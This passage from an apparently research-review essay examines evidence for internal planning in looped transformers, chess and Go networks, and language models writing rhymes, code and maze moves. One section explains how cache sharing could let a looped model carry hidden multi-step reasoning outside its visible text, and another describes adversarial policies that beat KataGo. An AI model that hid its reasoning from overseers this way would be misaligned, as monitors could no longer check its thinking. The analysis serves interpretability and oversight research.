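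The lack of recurrence was also a smaller obstacle than the barrier argument implies. Ordinary transformers, which have no loop, learned to find paths in graphs, and even in Sokoban, a non-recurrent network had a readable plan. Recurrence seems to make repeated procedures easier to learn and extend, but short searches don't seem to require it.

### Three passes and the Sokoban network's many

Inkling 2 Mini runs 48 layers for each token, which, counting layer runs alone, is more than enough for the kind of search found in Sokoban. In the level with two equally good routes, the Sokoban network settled on one during its third move, after at most 27 layer runs. Its layers also do less than Inkling's, because they mostly link neighbouring squares, whereas attention can link any two tokens in a single layer.

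The language models repeat the same weights fewer times, however. The Sokoban network had applied its layers up to nine times by the end of that third move, whereas Inkling applies its looped layers three times per token and GLM-5.4 only twice. With so few repetitions, most steps of a long procedure would have to take place within a single pass, through layers with different weights. In this respect, the models are still close to ordinary transformers. Sesodia and colleagues found that the split between layers and repetitions affects learning. At the highest learning rate, networks with 16 layers run twice never solved the task, while those with eight layers run four times solved it in at least four of five attempts. This finding also comes from toy networks and may not hold for a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

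The largest difference is in memory. The Sokoban network's hidden state carries its plan from one move to the next, but in a typical looped transformer, the loop starts over for each token. The new token can use what earlier tokens left in the model's cache, a store of intermediate results for attention, but each pass normally reads only its own part of the cache. A result from the third pass on one token therefore can't reach the first pass on the next unless the model outputs it as text.

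Developers can remove this restriction, as *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* explains. Huginn's design lets different passes share parts of the cache to save memory. If a model makes ten passes but its cache has only five parts, the sixth pass overwrites the results of the first. When the next token makes its first pass, it reads what the previous token computed on its sixth. Each token can then add about five passes to a hidden chain, so 100 tokens could carry a chain of roughly 500 passes, regardless of the visible text. Such a model would be much more like the Sokoban network than one would expect from its number of passes per token.

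Sharing the cache between passes hurts performance, at least in small models. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Sharing the cache between the two passes halved the cache's size but made the model perform worse, so its developers released the version with separate caches. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works, or whether Pachocki's bound applies to each token or to everything the model computes while writing an answer.

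## Chess and Go networks as an intermediate case

Chess networks are closer to language models than the Sokoban network is, and researchers can still examine their internals. The best studied is the network in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess program. It has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network and roughly as many as the smallest GPT-2. It is a transformer with 15 layers and no loop, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its developers built it to win games, and chess is too complex for any simple procedure to solve. But researchers can usually check whether a move was right by using a chess engine, a program that searches through possible continuations.

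Leela is still very different from a language model. It reads no text, writes no reasoning and plays only one game. Any two squares can attend to each other, whereas a token in a language model can't attend to later tokens. Leela's developers also built in some knowledge of chess by including in each square's input which other squares a piece could reach from there in one move.

### Learning from a search program

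In normal play, Leela's network works inside Monte Carlo tree search, an explicit search that builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The network suggests moves to try and estimates who is winning, and the search visits a move more often when it leads to positions with better estimates. The program then plays the most visited move.

The network's training targets come from this search, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. If π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gives that move, training minimises:

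−Σ π(a) log p(a)

For example, if the search spent 600 of its 800 visits on a knight sacrifice and 200 on a quiet move, training would push the network towards giving those moves probabilities of 75% and 25%. The network receives only how the visits were divided, not the continuations that the search examined.

The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward, with no planner to imitate, but Leela's training data contain a planner's choices. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weak evidence that reward alone produces planning. It is better evidence on whether a network that imitates a planner's choices learns to look ahead itself. Pretraining on text raises a similar question, because people plan much of what they write.

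### Evidence of look-ahead two turns ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the explicit search and studied a single forward pass of the network. To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, they started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second.

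They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, because there was no reason to expect the network to represent the correct line for them. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. To a player who hasn't seen the rook move, the first move appears to lose a knight for nothing. If Leela looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about h4.

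The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made small random changes to each position, such as removing a piece, and kept the changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a drop of this size would lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

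The comparison figure for each puzzle was the largest effect among all squares except the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The third move's landing square mattered most in the middle layers, and the first move's mattered most in the late layers.

One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, seems to carry information from the later square back to the earlier one. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this head can't be the whole mechanism.

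Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers identified 78 of these among the network's 360 heads, for knights, bishops and rooks. They then stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

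Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move. Given the first move's landing square t₁, it scores every square y using the activations h for the two squares:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here U, V and c are learned. The probe predicted the correct landing square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The 92% refers only to the landing square, although the paper describes the result as predicting the best move two turns ahead. A second probe predicts where the piece starts.

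Leela could instead have memorised tactical patterns. A pattern such as "sacrifice on g6 when a rook can reach h4" would also make h4 important and easy to decode. The piece-movement heads are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since they appear to compute consequences from the current position, but they don't rule out more flexible patterns. The filter also favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. These made up 47% of puzzles before filtering and 83% after, and the results were weaker in puzzles without this feature.

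### Longer lines and alternative moves

If Leela uses a general procedure, the same components should help with moves further ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this by sorting puzzles according to which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most groups, though the size of the effect varied greatly. L12H12 was involved here too, and seemed to respond to a certain arrangement of squares whether it came early or late in the line.

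The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its square had a small effect, and in the group of puzzles Cruz examined most closely, the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The result is better described as clear look-ahead to the third move, substantial but uneven look-ahead to the fifth, and traces of look-ahead to the seventh.

Jenner and colleagues had looked at only one line per puzzle, so they couldn't say whether Leela compares several. To find out, Cruz needed positions where the network gave substantial probability to two first moves, at least 30% each, and was at least 70% confident about how each line would continue. The player's moves also had to use different squares in the two lines. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the criteria.

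In these puzzles, patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences at once. This is the closest that research on Leela has come to showing search, but part of the effect may be arithmetic. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. For example, suppose two moves have 48% each and the rest share 4%. If patching halves the second move's weight before the network rescales the total to 1, the first move rises to 63%, even though its own weight hasn't changed.

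The experiment suggests that Leela looks ahead along two lines in the same forward pass, but it isn't evidence that Leela compares their outcomes before the output stage. Nobody has found connections in Leela like those that make routes compete in the Sokoban network. L12H12 seems to carry information along each line separately. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

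### Correct answers that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, while Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They used a method called the logit lens, passing the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not at the end. They call these forgotten puzzles.

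Filters like those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. For each forgotten puzzle, the full network also had to give the player's later moves a probability above 50% when given the positions where they arise. Leela could therefore recognise the winning continuation after someone else had played the first move.

Look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and probes identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Removing the single L12H12 weight again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

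The network usually replaced a forcing move, such as a check or capture, with a quieter one. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. The researchers suggest that the last layers apply a learned preference for safe play, which helps in most games but is wrong in these positions. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

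To test this explanation, they changed the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network newly solved 519 and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change may do more than uncover a suppressed answer. It makes Leela play more aggressively, and the aggressive move is often right in a puzzle.

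Leela's preference for the wrong move comes from how the network generalised, not from its training objective. When run on these positions, the search that produces the training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training would have favoured that move if the positions had come up.

A language model with a working look-ahead mechanism may not act on its result, so testing only the model's final answers can miss look-ahead that took place.

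### Imitating an engine without searching

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim about what networks can do without explicit search. They had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

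If Q(s, a) is the network's estimate for move a in position s, the program plays:

argmax over legal moves a of Q(s, a)

The program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position. Ordinary code generates these moves and picks the best, so the network only has to evaluate each one. Any further look-ahead would have to happen inside the network.

The table compares the largest transformer with other systems, including DeepMind's self-taught game program AlphaZero and the general language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. To solve a puzzle, a system had to play the whole winning sequence. The Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, come from a tournament that didn't include GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

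| System | Explicit search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
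| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | – | 66.5% |

The transformer also reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It can't have memorised the puzzle answers, since only 1.33% of the positions appeared in its training data.

Any look-ahead that Leela's network has learned falls far short of replacing the explicit search used to train it. Leela gained 566 Elo points from 400 simulations. A player rated d Elo points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game on average, so the version with search should take about 96% of the points against the version without it.

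Ruoss and colleagues don't establish how their transformer works internally. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead as Leela does, since the two are similar in design and strength. Depth seems to matter, because among networks with the same number of parameters, those with four layers solved 40.5% of puzzles, those with eight solved 79.5% and those with 16 solved 81.3%. Performance then fell slightly at 32 layers. The gain from four to eight layers could come from search, but better pattern recognition could also need eight layers. If each layer let the network search one step further, performance might be expected to keep improving with depth, although poor training could hold back a very deep network.

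The transformer also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all led to a certain win, it sometimes switched between winning plans and allowed a draw. It receives only the current position, so unlike the Sokoban network, it can't carry a plan from one move to the next.

### Chess in unfamiliar positions

A player that calculates from the rules should adapt to strange positions better than one that relies on familiar patterns. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best move. They removed every training position that could arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the network on positions of this kind.

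In most kinds of unfamiliar position, the network made legal moves at least 96% of the time. It solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles, close to its 58.8% on ordinary ones. In an extreme set with up to 15 white knights, its moves were legal 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

Complete games revealed a larger weakness. In Chess960, the rules of movement stay the same but the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The researchers ran tournaments against Stockfish at reduced strength:

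- In standard chess, the network finished 214 Elo points above Stockfish's level 1.
- In Chess960, it finished 24 points below level 1.
- In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it finished last, behind five versions of an engine adapted to the game.

Most of the Chess960 gap disappeared against opponents on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches just as it does in standard chess.

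This is probably evidence that the network relies heavily on familiar patterns, but it doesn't rule out look-ahead. A network that looks ahead would also do worse if it had learned to judge the resulting positions from ordinary games. In Horde, for example, Black wins by capturing every white piece, so a network that calculated perfectly would still choose bad moves if it judged the outcome by the usual rules. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to repeat the patching experiments on unfamiliar positions and see whether look-ahead itself breaks down.

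Language models trained on chess games would be an even closer comparison. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Adam Karvonen showing that a model trained on the written moves of games tracks the current board. Planning in text requires this ability, but tracking the board isn't look-ahead. No published study appears to trace future moves inside such a model, or inside a language model trained on chess with reinforcement learning.

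### Ladders in Go

There is less evidence about the internals of Go networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) reports that probes could find human Go concepts in two networks, but it doesn't test whether either network represents future moves.

The most relevant study, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du et al., 2023), examines how the Go network Leela Zero evaluates ladders. A ladder is a long forced sequence in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. The chase normally ends in capture at the edge, but a single stone in its path can let the group escape. A person might work out the outcome by imagining a dozen or more moves.

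The researchers made 50 pairs of positions, with and without such a stone. Leela Zero typically gave the chasing move a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked. Most of this difference passed through one of the network's 256 channels. Patching that channel in the first five layers reproduced 79.9% of the effect, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. Information can spread only two squares per layer in each direction, so the network determined whether the path was clear about as early as its design allows.

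The study shows where the network stores the answer, but not how it computes it. The network might simulate the chase, extend a path across the board much as the Sokoban network does, or check the diagonal for stones. Checking the diagonal would be enough for these positions and would require no representation of individual moves. KataGo, a stronger Go program, would be a poor choice for studying this question because its network receives the results of ladders as inputs, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

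### How KataGo loses to weak opponents

KataGo provides evidence that a strong network's judgement can be fragile. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

This opponent won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the opponent won 97.3% of games. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game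 records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games without computer help.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move.

A comment in the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* offers a possible explanation. Judging large rings correctly may require a more complicated algorithm, and weak rings of this size probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes. A reader of the Leela Zero study suggests that the network may count eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone, in which case the count could travel around a ring and include the same eye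 twice. Researchers haven't confirmed this, but Wang and colleagues found that a few channels in layer 26 distinguish positions with a ring from almost identical positions without one.

The defeats are good evidence that KataGo relies on heuristics to evaluate groups, but not evidence that it doesn't search. Its program explicitly searches millions of positions and still loses, because the search relies on the network's mistaken evaluations. More search helped somewhat, but compensating for the error this way took a lot of computation. If a language model fails on an unusual problem, we likewise can't tell from the failure whether it compared several plans, because it could have compared them and judged them badly.

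### From look-ahead to search

Leela has no loop, so the chess results further weaken the argument that internal look-ahead requires recurrence. Leela is also a more realistic example than the graph-searching transformers, since its developers trained it to play well rather than to demonstrate a mechanism. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, the chess studies explain particular mechanisms and leave most of the network's algorithm unknown.

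The puzzle filter limits how far the results extend even within chess. It removed many positions because the weaker network could solve them, so the remaining 2.5% is not an estimate of how often Leela looks ahead. Leela could look ahead in many easier positions or in almost none. The 92% accuracy applies only to difficult puzzles that have one best line and that Leela had already solved.

Search requires considering alternative lines, evaluating each and choosing between them, so looking two turns ahead along one line is not enough. Cruz's experiment provides evidence that Leela considers alternatives. Move probabilities must sum to one, so one move's probability can rise just because another's falls. To rule this out when testing for evaluation and choice, researchers could gradually worsen the outcome of one line while measuring the activations for the other before the output stage. If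 Leela compares the lines internally, the activations for the second line should increase as the first gets worse. If it scores each move separately, those activations should stay the same while only the second move's final probability rises.

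## Plans decoded from language models and from toy agents

The chess and Sokoban networks act on a board, so their plans would consist of moves. It is less clear what a plan would be in ordinary text. Most researchers looking for plans in language models try to find a single word that the model has not yet written, such as the rhyme at the end of the next line. If finding such a word is the same kind of result as decoding a route in Sokoban, there is already direct evidence that language models plan within a forward pass. If not, the two lines of research use the word "plan" to mean different things.

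### Predictable text

Decoding a future token isn't enough to show planning, as Hanna and Ameisen argue. Their example is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model can add 2 at each step, so it doesn't need to prepare later numbers. A successful probe may have picked up a pattern like this one, or information that the model holds but never uses.

Early work on future tokens mostly went no further than decoding them. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, Pal and colleagues predicted upcoming tokens from a model's activations in 2023 but didn't call this planning. In 2025, Dong and colleagues asked models to write stories, used probes on the prompt's activations to predict what the models would write, and counted successful prediction as planning. But successful prediction may not show planning, because a prompt that asks for a sad story about a dog already gives away a good deal of the story.

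Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. They fitted regressions that predicted later guesses from earlier activations. The fit was much worse for guesses further ahead, but for guesses eight tokens ahead it improved as the list grew, until the regressions accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's plan shifts at first, because a human-written prompt is unlike the model's own text, and stabilizes as the model writes more.

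The later numbers may be predictable without any planning, because the researchers always took the model's most likely token, and long lists generated this way often fall into repeating patterns. Later numbers then follow from the present ones, as in 0, 2, 4, 6. The researchers also fitted each regression at a given point in the list to only 69 sequences, with thousands of activations as possible predictors, which makes a close fit easy to get. Changing the activations and checking whether the later guesses change would help distinguish planning from these alternatives.

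### Rabbit or habit

Researchers at Anthropic intervened in this way in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed in a way that suited the new ending. The researchers also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

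This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the intervention changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the plan?* that the poetry study rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

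### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea behind the rhyme study into two conditions, both of which a model must meet:

- **Forward planning.** The model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

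The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the next word is "is", which the model could predict without representing "Austin". If the representation of "Austin" doesn't help produce "is", the model has only retrieved a fact early.

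Choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun meets both conditions if the noun determines the article. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models do this better, and tested whether features for the noun were responsible. They found these features with transcoders, separate networks that predict a feed-forward step's output from its input using only a few active features. When they switched off the features for "accountant" and similar nouns, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Almost nothing changed where "a" was correct, which makes sense because a model can get "a" right by default.

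The "accountant" feature promotes "an" largely through other features, including some that promote the article, rather than by pushing the output towards it directly. When the researchers changed the feature while holding all the others fixed, so that it could act on the output only directly, the effect was much weaker.

Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a counting task in which the model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". To choose "is" over "are", the model has to anticipate the answer, 1. Larger models do this using features for the answer, and they are much less plausibly storing "is 1" as a unit than "an accountant".

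These results are convincing but involve very short plans. To look for longer plans, the researchers had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfied the forward condition.

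The backward condition requires that the second line also lead up to the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from the lines the models had written with and without the intervention, then asked the models to finish both while still pushing them towards the new rhyme. The models succeeded about equally often with either line, so the altered line had done little to prepare for its ending.

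In most of the successful couplets, the models seem to have written the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end. A few circuits in the largest models contained something more like a plan, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call this local planning because it covers a phrase rather than a whole line.

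They suggest that pretraining gives models little reason to plan further ahead. During pretraining, the model always receives the correct earlier words from the text, even where it would have written something else, so choosing the wrong article ("a" or "an") doesn't make the following noun harder to predict. A model that had to continue from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, might face more pressure to plan.

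### What happens at the line break

The line break after the first line is a better place to look for a planned rhyme than the line's last word. A model can rhyme without planning by looking back at the last word, and the activations there contain the word's sound whether or not the model has planned anything. A line break has no sound of its own, so if the rhyme is present in its activations, the model has moved it there.

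In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined both places in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme the model would write, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. As a control, they tried to predict tokens eight places ahead in ordinary text, where the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is.

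In the largest models, the probes worked well at the line break in couplets. Ma and Rui compared the probes' accuracy there with their accuracy at the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the other two families, only the largest models had a gap clearly above zero. Taken alone, these results might suggest that models in all three families learn to plan rhymes as they get larger.

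The researchers then took pairs of first lines with different rhymes and used activation patching to copy the activations at one token from one run to the other. Patching at the line break made Gemma-3-27B adopt the other rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The effect was near zero in every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though a probe could read the rhyme from the line break.

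In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word changes the rhyme until about layer 30, and patching the line break changes it after that. Most of the transfer depends on five attention heads. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the model switched rhymes in 57% of completions, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

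This is the clearest case in language models of information that researchers can decode but the model doesn't seem to use. The same distinction applies to individual features. According to an early result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour.

The patching experiment used only five pairs of lines, and its success rates varied a lot between pairs. It measured whether the rhyme changed, but not whether the words before it led up to the new rhyme. Gemma-3-27B therefore meets the forward condition at the line break, but the experiment doesn't test the backward condition.

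### Do small models plan?

Maar and colleagues reach a more generous conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call planning a universal mechanism that is present even in the smallest. Their method is to add a steering vector to the activations at a single token. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, the vector is:

v = 1.5 × (mean activation for "-ain" lines − mean activation for "-ick" lines)

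In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the vector added, it tended to end the line with "sun and rain". Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, though less well in those worst at rhyming. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma2 9B.

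Steering at the last word is weak evidence of forward planning because it is close to replacing "brick" with "lane" in the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, by attending back to that word, would also change its ending.

The evidence for backward planning is better. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have led towards it. Lines written under steering also led towards the new rhyme, about as often as ordinary lines led towards theirs.

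Differences between the tests may explain why Hanna and Ameisen found almost no backward planning in couplets, in a model family that Maar and colleagues also studied. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden small differences between the lines. Maar and colleagues removed the push, so their test is probably more sensitive, but it may also detect things other than planning. First lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" share topics as well as a sound, so their average may carry both. A vector that made the model write about the evening would make "night" a more likely ending, even if the model hadn't chosen the rhyme in advance.

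A similar difficulty affects their second task, in which models answered questions with phrases such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed both the article and the noun in all 23 models. But the questions used to produce the steering vector called for different articles as well as different nouns, so the vector may have contained both. Hanna and Ameisen avoid this problem by changing features for the noun itself.

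Both teams found that models handle different tasks with different circuits. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the rhyme's influence to two attention heads, which contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen describe models acquiring planning abilities piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases. Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted roughly this pattern, expecting a language model to use separate circuits for chess and Go. These findings are evidence against a general planner that the model uses whenever foresight would help, at least in models of this size.

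### Planning and improvising in code

Losing a planned step has clearer consequences in code, because the program usually fails. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B as it solved 60 short programming problems. To count a case as planning, they required a feature that promotes a later token. Suppressing that feature early also had to change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. They classified a case as improvisation if the feature mattered only immediately before the later token.

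By this standard, the model planned in some tasks and improvised in others, sometimes switching from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. Before it wrote "digits", a feature for "sort" was active in layer 17 of 26. Suppressing this feature made the model write a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

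Other examples are harder to accept as plans. In one, the model had to compute a number from a formula containing n + 2, and the researchers traced its plan to write the "2" back to a feature in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The model can hardly have worked out a formula after one layer. The feature might instead supply something that later layers need to work out the formula, and suppressing it would then have the same effect as suppressing a plan.

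Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features passed the test. It had improvised its rhyme, whereas Haiku had planned ahead. Two models can produce equally good rhymes in different ways, so a rhyme alone is not evidence of planning.

### A language model in a maze

The Sokoban probes decode a sequence of actions, but none of these studies does. The nearest equivalent is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigated mazes. The model received each maze as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in writing before choosing each move. On 7×7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15×15 grids.

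The researchers recorded activations before the model began to reason and again after it finished, immediately before its first move. They trained small transformers, called decoders, to predict up to ten moves from these activations. Each decoder had to output all the moves at once, so it couldn't build a route by extending its own earlier predictions. The first five moves counted as correct only if all five were right. The figures below are for the best decoder, which had two layers.

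| | Next move | First five moves |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four directions | 25% | 0.1% |
| Decoder, before reasoning | 41.5% | 7.3% |
| Decoder, after reasoning | 66.5% | Below 7.3% |

Random guessing gets five moves right with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so 7.3% is roughly 75 times the chance rate. The two best results come from different moments, because the decoder did better after reasoning when predicting up to four moves, and better before reasoning when predicting five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the wider layout of the maze towards the next move.

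The 66.5% is weak evidence about hidden planning, because the model has usually written down its choice of move by then. For the same reason, the paper avoids using the probabilities of the model's answers as a measure of uncertainty. The 41.5% is more interesting, because at that point the model has read the maze but hasn't written anything about it.

Guessing at random is also too easy a comparison. An agent that knows where it is going rarely doubles back, and in a corridor it keeps moving in the same direction. As an invented example, suppose that an agent's first move is to the right in 35% of mazes and that it repeats its previous move 70% of the time. Someone who always guessed "right" five times, without looking at any activations, would be correct with probability:

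0.35 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 8.4%

This is better than the decoder's 7.3%. The real agent's habits may be weaker, but Arghal and colleagues don't report a baseline that accounts for them. Even a decoder that did decode the first move could get the rest from habit. If an agent kept moving in the same direction 65% of the time, a decoder that got the first move right 41.5% of the time and repeated it would reach about 7.3%.

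The decoder could also have computed part of the route itself. Other probes located the agent and the goal in the model's activations, on average to within two squares. If the goal is below and to the right of the agent, a decoder needs very little computation to predict moves down and to the right. Arghal and colleagues argue that the decoder wasn't computing the route, since a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one, and a decoder that solved mazes should benefit from more layers. This makes it unlikely that the decoder computed routes around many walls, but it wouldn't need four layers to predict moves roughly towards the goal. These doubts apply less to the Sokoban probes, which were linear and which Bush and colleagues compared with probes trained on the raw board.

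A fairer baseline would be the same decoder trained on the positions of the agent and the goal and the agent's typical move sequences, but not on the activations. If the decoder with activations did much better than this baseline on mazes where the shortest route first leads away from the goal, that would be good evidence of a plan.

The causal tests didn't supply this evidence either. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a maze so that a different move became optimal, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers together changed it only at the maze's tokens or at the token just before the answer. The first is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, and the second is almost the same as replacing its answer, so neither shows that the model follows a plan stored in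 between.

The model may still have a plan even though single-layer patching failed, since it may spread the information over several layers. But the result differs greatly from that in the Sokoban network, where editing the plan in one layer was enough to send the player along another route.

The later moves also came from later responses, each with its own reasoning. Unlike the Sokoban network, GPT-OSS-20B can reason again from the new map, so even a correct five-move prediction might reflect choices the model will make later rather than a plan it has already formed.

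### One path or several

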